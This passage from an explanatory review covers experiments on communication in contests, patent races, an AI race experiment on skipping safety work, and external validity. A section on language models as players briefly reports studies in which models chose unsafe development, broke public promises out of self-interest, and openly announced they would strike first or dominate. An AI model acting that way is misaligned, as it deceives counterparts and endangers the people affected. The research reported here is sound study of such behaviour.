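| Both teams | 18.9 | 20.1 | 9.9 |
| One team only: the team with chat | 13.6 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| One team only: the silent team | 8.9 | 11.3 | 12.0 |

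When both teams could chat, players spent 80 percent more than in the version without chat and earned about half as much. Teammates' contributions were closer together, so less money was wasted within teams, but the extra competition cost far more than this saved. Players also spent well over the 15 francs that theory predicts for united teams, even though any one of them could have stopped their team's spending from counting by contributing nothing.

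When only one team could chat, it earned somewhat more than teams in contests without chat, though the difference was not significant. Its rival earned significantly less than teams in those contests. One-sided chat therefore mostly moved money from the silent team to the chatting team, and their combined earnings fell only slightly.

Two research assistants classified the chats. When both teams could talk, members encouraged each other to spend more and win in 33 percent of the chats, and proposed spending less in 23 percent. Contributions were about 6 francs higher after encouragement to spend more and 11 francs lower after proposals to spend less, although players may have been announcing what they already planned to do. One participant argued for spending more by writing, "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning."

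Coordination is unusually valuable when only the lowest contribution counts, so talk may have a different effect under other rules. *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) found almost no free riding under this rule, but when only the highest contribution counted, weaker players left most of the effort to the strongest one. Cason and his coauthors expect talk to raise spending under such rules too. Using teams of unequal size, Zhang (2016) found no significant difference in average contributions between teams that could chat and teams that had to decide unanimously. Chat was therefore about as good as a formal rule at making a team act together.

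### Why teams choose to talk

Teams could avoid this harm if both kept their internal chats closed. Cason and colleagues tested whether they would by having 24 other teams play ten rounds in silence and then vote on whether to open a chat for the next ten. The teams voted again before the last ten rounds. A team could chat only if all three members agreed.

Of the 72 players, 65 voted to open the chat in the first vote and 68 in the second. The seven who voted against it the first time were on seven different teams, so every team would have opened its chat under majority rule. Under the strict rule, 17 teams could chat after the first vote and 20 after the second. The teams that voted to open a chat competed about as hard as teams that had been given one without asking.

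In theory, a selfish team has good reason to vote this way. If both teams are silent and everyone spends 8, each person earns 22. If one team opens its channel, its members can agree to spend 14, which earns each of them about 24 and leaves each silent rival with about 14. Opening the channel should never make a team worse off, whatever its rivals do, but both teams earn less if both open their channels than if neither does. The researchers therefore compare the vote to a prisoner's dilemma.

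Average earnings in the original versions of the game fit that description only partly.

| | Rivals silent | Rivals chat |
|---|---|---|
| Own team silent | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| Own team chats | 22.7 | 9.9 |

Silent teams earned slightly more than teams with a chat when their rivals could chat, but the difference was not statistically significant, and players could not have known about it when they voted. If the difference were real, the choice would resemble the game of chicken more than a prisoner's dilemma, and a team that was sure its rivals would talk should stay silent.

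Money was probably not the only reason for such lopsided votes. Players may have liked chatting, or wanted to win more often even if it cost them money. Only one of the 17 teams that had opened a chat closed it again. Its members had agreed to spend 34 francs each, more than half of the prize, and one of them then contributed nothing. The team's next vote was not unanimous.

### Talk between rivals

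In *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, talk between teams had the opposite effect from talk within them. Sheremeta reports similar results from experiments in which a team's total spending counts.

Individual rivals can restrain themselves even more. In an experiment by Christine Harbring, two people competed for a fixed prize that went to whoever chose the higher effort. Pairs who could exchange messages beforehand chose about a quarter as much effort as pairs who could not, according to *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* (Sutter and Strassmair, 2007).

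In a contest between teams, a member has to persuade the others on the team. Sutter and Strassmair studied this problem with students in Innsbruck. Two teams of three played ten rounds in which each player chose an effort from 0 to 100. An effort of e cost the player e²/100. Each unit of effort also earned the player's team 1.5 units of money, whereas effort in a Tullock contest produces nothing of value. After a random shock to each team's output, the team with the higher output received 90 from the other team, or 30 per member.

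For a selfish player, another unit of effort brings 0.5 from the team's shared revenue. If the teams are level, it also raises the chance of winning by 1/80, which adds 0.75 because each member earns 60 more by winning than by losing. The player should raise their effort until the next unit costs 1.25, which happens at 62.5. To maximize their combined earnings, all six players should ignore the transfer between the teams and count the full 1.5 that each unit produces, which gives an effort of 75. A team whose members maximize only their own combined earnings should choose the maximum of 100.

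| Who could communicate | Average effort | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 58.1 | 46.4 |
| Pairs made up of one member from each team | 59.7 | 46.5 |
| Everyone, in a single public chat | 75.8 | 50.4 |
| Teammates only | 89.3 | 50.1 |
| Teammates, with the option of writing to everyone | 81.3 | 49.4 |

Chat among teammates again made them compete hard, but this time it raised profits, because effort was productive and players without chat supplied too little of it. Adding the other team to the conversation lowered average effort to almost exactly 75, but players cooperated less than this average suggests. Only 8 percent of choices were close to 75, and 31 percent were at the maximum. Many players evidently refused to hold back while others compensated for them.

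Talk between pairs made up of one player from each team had no effect. A pair that agreed to hold back could not commit the other four players, and many of these conversations consisted of complaints about teammates.

Players who could choose their audience wrote to the other team in fewer than half of the rounds, often just to say hello. Teammates sometimes proposed lying to their rivals. Writing to the other team did not by itself lower effort, but average effort was 70 when the teams used the shared chat to agree on joint actions and 84 when they made no agreement. One effective proposal was to take turns winning, which kept the teams from pushing each other toward the maximum effort, which was expensive for both.

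In this game, restrained teams would choose less effort than united teams but more than silent players chose. Sutter and Strassmair therefore ran another version in which the joint optimum, 29, was below the selfish equilibrium of about 43. Teams of two that shared a public chat chose 44 on average, only slightly less than the silent teams' 47. The difference came mainly from the first half of the session. The teams that talked still earned significantly more, partly because their choices varied less. Public talk restrained these teams much less than private messages restrained the individual players in Harbring's experiment.

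### When only the leaders talk

In many real conflicts, only a few representatives talk to the other side. Heine and Riedl studied this case with 360 participants in Maastricht. In most of the experiment, a randomly chosen member of each team spent first, and the other three saw the amount before choosing their own. Some of these leaders could chat privately with the opposing leader for 45 seconds before each of the 15 rounds. Heine and Riedl also varied who controlled the prize. In some teams all members shared it equally, and in others the leader received it all and could distribute it freely.

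Talk between leaders lowered spending when the prize was shared equally, but not when leaders controlled the prize. In the teams that shared equally and whose leaders talked, spending fell over time and ended up significantly below that of the other teams with leaders. But it was not significantly lower than in teams with neither leaders nor talk, so talk may only have offset an increase that came with having leaders.

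These leaders often gave everyone an equal share, but they tended to pay less to members who had spent less than the leader. Followers therefore had a reason to spend more, whatever the leaders had said to each other. Leaders who controlled the prize also discussed low spending less often.

In Heine and Riedl's experiment, leaders without control of the prize spent about 14 tokens less after suggesting low amounts, but about 10 more after small talk. Heine and Riedl treat these figures as exploratory because they did not decide what the leaders talked about, but Sutter and Strassmair had also found that lower effort went with specific agreements, not with the number of messages.

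### Races with a finishing line

A patent race is a contest over time in which firms can see who is ahead and the first to reach the finish line wins. Many experiments on these races study how spending changes with the gap between rivals.

Large gaps between rivals should discourage spending. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 60 in a Tullock contest, but one is behind, so each dollar it spends buys half a lottery ticket while the other's buys a whole one. In equilibrium, each spends about 13, compared with 15 if they were evenly matched. If the weaker rival's dollars buy only a tenth of a ticket, each spends about 5. The weaker rival has little to gain by trying, so the stronger one can spend less too. Chowdhury and colleagues call this the discouragement effect and report that experimenters see it more clearly in the weaker rivals.

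In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a similar prediction in two-player races. In every round, each player chose to take no steps towards the finishing line, one step at a low cost, or two steps at more than three times that cost. If both players paid to move, each gained one extra step by learning from the other. Players who crossed the line together with equal scores shared the prize.

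Suppose two players are level and each needs six more steps. Going slowly moves a player two steps a round at a cost of 1, and going fast moves a player three steps at a cost of 4. If both go fast, they finish in two rounds and each spends 8. If both go slowly, they finish in three rounds and each spends 3. They share the prize either way, so going slowly would save each of them 5. But a player who speeds up while the other goes slowly takes the lead, so in equilibrium both go fast. In theory, a player who falls at least two steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows down.

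The participants broadly behaved this way, investing most when they were level, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. Races that began level lost more of the possible gains than races in which one player had a head start, and longer races lost more than short ones. Races with a head start still lost some of the gains, although theory predicts no loss.

Earlier experiments do not all agree. Kassab and Xie report that in Daniel Zizzo's 2002 experiment, where progress was uncertain, leaders invested no more than followers. In a later experiment with a series of prizes and no fixed end, people responded less to the details of the race than theory predicts, and a model that allows for mistakes described their behavior better. In an experiment by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, stronger product-market competition raised research spending by firms that were level but lowered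 it among laggards. Overall, the evidence that rivals spend most when they are level is fairly good, but it is less clear how much leaders and followers differ.

Level rivals also have the most to save by agreeing on a slower pace. In an experiment Damiano Silipo published in 2005, players could invest jointly or independently. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at first than those who started at different distances from the finish, but their cooperation broke down as they neared it. This resembles the defection near the end of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Close to the finish, a player can win the whole prize by breaking away and has little future cooperation left to lose.

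### Agreements about research

Whether rivals should agree to do more research or less depends on spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to another. Suppose a research project costs a firm 10 and saves it 8 in production costs. With full spillovers, it saves the rival 8 as well. Neither firm would pay for the project alone, but if both run one, each gains 6. The firms face a public goods problem and should agree to do more research.

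Now suppose the project, which costs 10, has no spillovers and instead lets the firm take 12 of profit from its rival. Each firm gains 2 by running the project, whatever the other does. If both run it, the transfers cancel out and each firm is 10 worse off. Both firms would earn more if they agreed to do less research.

### When restraint is collusion

A group that keeps its members from free riding on a public good seems admirable. Competing firms do much the same thing when they keep each other from cutting prices or working harder, but economists call this collusion, and it harms people outside the agreement.

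Sutter and Strassmair take the view of an employer who sets up tournaments to make staff work harder. They advise companies to help teammates talk and to limit talk between competing teams. At Sony Music, for example, record labels compete with each other for funds, and their promotion departments usually held their weekly telephone conferences at the same time, possibly to stop them from coordinating. Sheremeta describes a field experiment in an orange grove, where people picked 35 percent more when their team competed with another for a bonus. If the teams had agreed to work less hard, the pickers would have saved effort, but the owner would have had a smaller harvest.

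In a pure Tullock contest, spending produces nothing and only affects who wins. If two rivals for a prize of 60 agree to spend nothing instead of 15 each, together they gain 30. Whether society as a whole gains depends on how the spending would have affected outsiders.

| What each franc of spending does to outsiders | Rivals' gain from restraint | Outsiders' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings them 2 francs' worth of benefit | 30 | −60 | −30 |
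| Nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Does them 2 francs' worth of harm | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Research on a useful drug belongs in the top row if patients benefit from getting it sooner. Preparations for a war that would also devastate neutral countries belong in the bottom row. A single industry can contain both kinds of spending, so competition law has to distinguish agreements that may help outsiders, such as one to avoid a dangerous shortcut, from agreements that hurt them, such as one to raise prices. The rivals' enthusiasm for an agreement doesn't show whether it helps outsiders, because the rivals gain the same 30 in every row.

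## Experiments framed as a race to build AI

The patent-race experiments measured how much rivals spend on winning. In a race to build AI, the main worry is that developers will skip safety work to save time. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose whether to do so and paid them according to the results.

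### The model behind the experiment

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) had already modeled such a race mathematically. Developers in the model either take safety precautions or skip them and work faster. A developer that skips them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large and within reach, it outweighs everything the developers earn along the way.

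Suppose that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, and that the prize is worth 2 points per round of safe development. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, so each earns 1 point a round. Two unsafe developers also share it but finish sooner, so each earns 1.5 × (1 − p). An unsafe developer who races a safe one wins the whole prize and earns 3 × (1 − p), while the safe one gets nothing. Both are better off if both are safe when

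1 > 1.5 × (1 − p), or p > 1/3.

Developers may still choose to be unsafe, because the model assumes that they tend to imitate whoever earns more. If half of them are safe, a safe developer earns 0.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2.25 × (1 − p), so safe developers earn more only if p is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 percent the dilemma zone. When p is 60 percent, for example, an unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe rival, two safe ones earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 0.6 each, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

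In this model, safety rules help the teams only inside the dilemma zone. At lower levels of risk, all the teams would do better by taking the risk, and at higher levels they would be careful without rules. The zone grows with the number of teams, because a larger group is more likely to include one that skips safety precautions and wins.

### How the race worked

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through the online platform Prolific and paired them at random. Each person played a company in a race for "technological supremacy." In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

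The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback, which cost them everything they had earned in the race. The risk equaled the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With the 60 percent cap, someone who chose Unsafe a third of the time faced a 20 percent risk. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback.

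The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race.

| Cap | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

With the two higher caps, players do much better if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who stays Safe, and it carries little risk. The rival can catch up by also choosing Unsafe, but only if the race lasts long enough. A selfish player who expects the other to stay Safe therefore still has a reason to break a promise to do the same.

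### The planned tests

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often with the 90 percent cap than with the 60 percent cap, and people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time with either cap. At that rate, a winner had about a 34 percent chance of losing everything with the lower cap and a 50 percent chance with the higher one. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked participants to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble people picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

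The researchers added the 10 percent cap later, because a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk. Players with this cap chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two versions was statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in the regressions. The three versions also ran on different dates and drew different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players with the 10 percent cap and 23 percent of those with the 60 percent cap. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a lower risk makes people less careful.

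### What the exploratory analyses suggest

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions and then looked for other patterns. Exploratory findings of this kind need confirmation, because a researcher who examines many possible relationships will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In a regression that also accounted for the player's own earlier choices and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen it. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it 70 percent of the time. The association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being generally less careful than others.

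The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is less solid, although the paper takes its title from this idea. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and only when the regression included the player's first choice in the race. By contrast, the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe suggest that they were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The researchers warn against interpreting these associations as causal, because a player's position and the rival's behavior both depend on everything that happened earlier.

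They suggest that players feared falling behind, but there is a simpler explanation in the payoffs. Losers cannot suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up can choose Unsafe without risk and earn 1.4 points more per round. This incentive would disappear if losers could also suffer setbacks.

With the 90 percent cap, a player can even score more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then switches to Unsafe stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 points. Choosing Unsafe from the start produces a tie and an expected 7 points.

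Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either and then copy their rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the simulated players strongly favored whatever paid best, they chose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time with the three caps. Real players did not become nearly so careful with the 90 percent cap. The simulation fits them better when its players choose much more randomly, but this only weakly supports the model, because enough randomness will shrink almost any predicted difference.

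### No talk and no shared disaster

The players passed a test on the rules, read that both had received the same instructions, and could see each other's choices, progress and risk. The danger was therefore close to common knowledge, yet more than half of their choices were Unsafe.

In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas everyone in the group stood to lose in the collective-risk games. The result therefore does not show that people would behave the same way when facing a shared catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models a race in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and safety lowers the risk of doom. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and doom becomes more likely once somebody wins. The experiment cannot test this, since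 it had only two players and no shared danger.

The players also could not talk, so the experiment did not test whether promises would have restrained them. The wider project had planned to test measures including sanctions for unsafe behavior, rewards for safe behavior and safety agreements with human participants, according to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*. The 2026 paper reports no experiments on these measures.

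*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what facilitators learned from running a role-playing game in which four or more states and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. Because the paper does not compare versions of the game, these insights can suggest hypotheses but cannot show the effect of any one feature of the race.

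### Language models as players

Researchers can run such games much more cheaply with language models than with human players. The results show how those models behave, which matters if people let them negotiate or make decisions, but are poor evidence of how people behave.

Pham and colleagues had seven models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the cap was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded to the danger much more sharply than people did. People also differed from each other far more than repeated runs of most models did.

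The models' choices depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players and found no consistent trend as the number of players grew. None of their races allowed communication.

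Other experiments let models talk, though not in this race. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models played ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. When the models could exchange one-sentence messages before each choice, mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. But without messages, two of the models mostly alternated between their options each round, even in a game where cooperating was always best. Messages may have helped partly by breaking this pattern, which has no obvious counterpart in people.

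In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), one-word messages raised cooperation among four different models from 0 to 97 percent in a stag hunt. But models may keep their promises less reliably when they can gain by defecting. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly chose whether to attack each other, and early wars were common. Some models used a public channel to propose rules and reassure the others, and some openly announced that they would strike first or dominate.

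The choice of model can matter as much as the game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models written scenarios about AI risks, such as a defense minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action best for both sides 98 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Changing the rules of the games improved outcomes by up to 31 percent, and mediation worked best.

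One experiment does provide evidence about people, though their partner was a model. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 participants chatted with GPT-5.2 while playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas with it. The participants cooperated often, and at first about as often as people in an earlier experiment had cooperated with each other.

### The most useful missing treatment

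Free conversation between the two rivals would be the most informative addition to the race experiment with human players. Making the setback wipe out both players' earnings would bring the game closer to a shared catastrophe, but would do less to remove the temptation to choose Unsafe. With the 60 percent cap, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a Safe rival would still expect 103 points, because they already bore the full risk of a setback. A shared loss would change a selfish player's calculation mainly when that player is behind, because they could no longer take risks without consequence to themselves.

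An experiment could combine the two changes in four versions of the race, with or without talk and with a private or a shared loss. Standard theory predicts that talk will do little in any of them, since breaking a promise to stay Safe can still earn a player more. If people behave as they did in Ostrom's experiments, talk should help in all of them. It might help most with a shared loss, if people are more reluctant to endanger someone they have just made an agreement with.

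Talk before the first round could be especially valuable if the exploratory findings are right. Players who choose Unsafe in response to a rival's Unsafe choice may need a promise only for the opening rounds, after which each can see that the other is keeping it. Another version of the experiment could let players talk only once, to test whether such agreements last when nobody can renew them.

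## Whether results from students carry over to firms and states

In the race experiment, participants playing AI companies competed for a £2 prize. In most of the other experiments, the players were students who could earn a few dozen dollars or euros. Governments and large firms can gain far more by breaking an agreement, and the people who decide for them are experienced and answer to others. Economists have argued for years about the external validity of these games, which is the degree to which their results hold for other people, stakes and settings.

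### What sceptics and defenders dispute

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that people in a laboratory respond to more than the money. In their model, a person who chooses an action a gets a total payoff of

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

In Levitt and List's model, W is the effect of an action on the person's wealth, and M is its moral cost or benefit. Both depend on the stakes, v. M also depends on n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and s, how closely others are watching. In a typical experiment the stakes are low and a researcher records every choice, which should make people behave better than usual. Volunteers may also be unusually eager to please. Levitt and List therefore expect more cooperation in laboratories than in many markets. They accept that laboratories can also understate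 cooperation, for instance among friends or comrades-in-arms, who have ties that anonymous players lack.

Context also affects how people play. Levitt and List report that defection in a prisoner's dilemma varied widely depending on whether players heard it called the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Players also interpret a game through their own experience. Orma players in Kenya recognized a public goods game as a *harambee*, a collection that households make for a road or a school, and gave generously. Managers might instead see the same game as a market in which they are supposed to win.

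Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reply that generalizing from one real market to another poses the same problem. The effect of letting people talk may depend on every other cause of the outcome, including the stakes and the people's experience. A study of one real market is therefore not automatically a better guide to another market than an experiment with students. Experimenters can at least vary the stakes, the participants and the degree of anonymity, and measure how much each one matters.

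Kessler and Vesterlund argue in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (2015) that most experimenters want to know the direction of an effect, not its size. The direction carries over unless other differences between the laboratory and the world reverse it, and Levitt and List themselves said it was likely to carry over. In a reply that Kessler and Vesterlund discuss, the economist Colin Camerer goes further, arguing that an experiment needs to match an outside setting if it is meant to guide policy, but not if it is meant to uncover general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund disagree because a general principle must also hold outside the laboratory.

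In social dilemmas, even the direction of communication's effect can depend on the game. Talk among teammates lowered earnings in Cason and colleagues' contests but raised them in Sutter and Strassmair's main tournament, where effort was productive. Someone who applies a result to the wrong game may expect the opposite of what happens, however closely the players resembled real decision-makers. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) cites an analysis of 86 studies in which differences in design and analysis caused more of the variation in results than differences between populations did. List, long a leading critic of laboratory evidence, now argues that economists need it alongside field experiments because only the laboratory can reliably create the conditions that a theory assumes.

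### Larger stakes

The British television show *Golden Balls* ended with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two contestants talked briefly and then secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both chose split, they shared it equally. If only one chose steal, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analyzed the choices of 574 contestants. The jackpots averaged £13,416, and the largest was £100,150.

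Contestants split 53 percent of the time, similar to the rate in many laboratory experiments. Both split in 31 percent of the episodes, one stole from the other in 44 percent, and both went home with nothing in 25 percent. Cooperation was highest, at 73 percent, for jackpots up to £500. It fell to about 45 percent as the jackpots grew, but hardly changed above roughly £1,500.

Levitt and List's model can produce both the fall and the plateau. Suppose a contestant is sure that the other person will split a jackpot of J pounds. Stealing then gains the contestant J/2 and costs the other person J/2. If it also causes embarrassment worth a fixed F pounds, and guilt worth k pounds for every pound taken, a contestant with a k below 1 steals when

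J/2 > F + k × J/2, or J > 2F/(1 − k).

If F is £200, a contestant who feels no guilt steals when the jackpot is above £400, and one with a k of 0.5 steals when it is above £800. Contestants with a k of 1 or more never steal, so cooperation falls as jackpots grow until only they still split.

About half of the contestants explicitly promised to split, and van den Assem and colleagues estimate that those who did were about 31 percentage points more likely to split. No other characteristic predicted cooperation as well. In He and colleagues' Amsterdam experiment, the gap between people who promised and people who didn't was about 65 points. Promises therefore seem to be a weaker signal of cooperation when people can win thousands of pounds, although the two games differ in other ways. Every pair on the show could talk, so we can't tell from it how much talk itself raised cooperation.

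*Malleable Lies* (2019) reports that contestants in a high-stakes television game of this kind cooperated less often if their statements were conditional or only implied an intention. People who plan to defect may prefer statements they can later defend as true. Van den Assem and colleagues, for instance, did not count "I came here to split" as a promise.

Contestants who received a promise were no more likely to split than those who did not. This seems to contradict the evidence for conditional cooperation, but the payoffs may explain why. In the Amsterdam game, defecting gained a player 4 whatever the partner did. On the show, stealing gained nothing if the other person stole and half the jackpot if the other person split. A believable promise therefore made stealing more tempting, which may have canceled out any wish to cooperate in return.

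Other evidence on stakes is mixed. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) also found less cooperation at higher stakes on *Golden Balls*. But van den Assem and colleagues cite studies of an American show, where the stakes made practically no difference, and a Dutch one, where cooperation rose with the stakes. Falk and Heckman cite an experiment in which people still repaid generous wages with extra effort when the payments were worth three months' income.

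People also seem to judge stakes by comparison. In the early episodes of *Golden Balls*, doubling the largest jackpot contestants could have reached raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points, presumably because the actual jackpot looked smaller. The effect disappeared in later episodes, whose contestants had more chances to watch the show beforehand. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* describes a similar pattern among 151 people who did not cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 yen. When they faced games with low, medium and high stakes together, they cooperated 72, 49 and 25 percent of the time. They may have used the low-stakes game to feel generous at little cost. Players who see no larger sum may take a small one seriously, so a small-stakes experiment does not necessarily show how people behave when nothing important is at stake.

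When there is a threshold, higher stakes don't necessarily increase the temptation to free ride, because the loss grows along with the cost of preventing it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, how much uncertainty cooperation can withstand depends on the ratio of the loss to the net cost of a chip. Multiplying every payoff by a million leaves that ratio unchanged, so it should not change the behavior of players who care only about average earnings.

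### Experienced decision-makers

On *Golden Balls*, students cooperated about as often as other contestants of similar age and education, though only about 50 contestants were students. Kessler and Vesterlund cite a review by Guillaume Fréchette of 13 studies that compared students with professionals in standard laboratory games. The professionals behaved more as economic theory predicts than the students did in only one of the studies. This is evidence against the idea that experienced people recognize the games' incentives and act selfishly.

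Some professionals behave even less selfishly than students. Levitt and List describe an experiment by Ernst Fehr and List in which chief executives in Costa Rica trusted others considerably more than students did, and were more trustworthy. The executives may behave this way at work too, but Levitt and List offer two other explanations. The executives may have cared more about how they looked to the researchers, or the sums may have been too small to matter to them.

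LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, studied people closer to international politics, including former members of the US House of Representatives, senior officials and corporate strategists. The participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. According to UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, these policymakers rejected low offers significantly more often than students did, and the most experienced were the most likely to reject them. They also tended to make more generous offers.

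This result is relevant to whether policymakers reach agreements, but it does not show whether they keep them, because the ultimatum game is not a social dilemma. If policymakers would rather lose money than accept an unfair share, disputes like those in Tavoni and colleagues' unequal groups could be at least as damaging among them as among students.

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, asked 95 members of the US policy elite, with an average of 22 years of relevant experience, whether they would join a trade agreement. The researchers varied how likely the participants' own country was to default later and whether the agreement included formal penalties. A 50 percent chance of default made participants significantly less willing to join, and the penalties did not explain this reluctance.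 The reluctance was stronger among participants who placed more weight on the future, which suggests they worried about their country's reputation or how others would respond.

Barrett and Dannenberg's students, by contrast, pledged about as much when the threshold was very uncertain, although few of them then kept their pledges. Experienced policymakers might respond to the same uncertainty by promising less, which would make their promises more credible but could leave the group with no agreement. The comparison is only suggestive, because the policymakers answered questions about an imaginary treaty. Hafner-Burton and her coauthors were also interested in countries that become unable to comply, whereas the students could have kept their pledges and chose not to.

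### People who decide for others

Politicians and executives make decisions on behalf of voters and shareholders. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues studied such decisions in the collective-risk game in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016). They divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three people, each with one representative who spent the country's combined money while the other two watched. In comparison groups, six or 18 people decided for themselves. Every group played the game three times, with the same money and target per person as in Milinski's 2008 experiment and a 90 percent risk of loss.

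| | Six individuals | Eighteen individuals | Six representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target in the first game | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Groups whose fair players made up for the selfish ones in the third game | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The experimenters picked the first representatives at random, yet these representatives contributed significantly less, relative to the target, than people who decided for themselves in groups of six. Being responsible for others, or being watched by them, apparently made people contribute less. By the third game, representatives had become better at making up for each other's low contributions. Success rates in that game did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that representatives do worse in the long run.

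Voters made the problem worse, because the representatives they re-elected after the first game had given significantly less than those they voted out. Before each election, candidates wrote down how they would play if elected. In the election after the second game, candidates who promised to give less than a fair share were overrepresented among the winners. Winners generally kept their promises, since those who had pledged to be selfish contributed less than those who had pledged to be fair.

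Players in social dilemmas usually make promises to each other, but the representatives made this promise to their own voters, so it could bind them to a selfish policy. They might feel less bound by a promise to the other countries if keeping it would lose them the next election. Wildschut and colleagues found a similar pressure among group members who expected to discuss their choices with teammates. Scrutiny by one's own side can make people behave worse, whereas Levitt and List worry that scrutiny in laboratories makes them behave too well.

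Joint decisions do not always reduce cooperation. In Cooper and Kagel's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, teams eventually cooperated more than individuals. Those teams could learn from their own results, while the representatives in Milinski and colleagues' experiment also had to win votes. A company's board may therefore behave differently from a government that faces an election.

### Behavior outside the laboratory

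In one of the best-known comparisons of behavior inside and outside the laboratory, described by Levitt and List, List studied experienced sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, buyers offered a price and dealers chose what quality to provide. The dealers rewarded generous offers with better quality, as students do. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were part of an experiment. There, higher offers brought better cards only when customers could have the quality checked and might come back.

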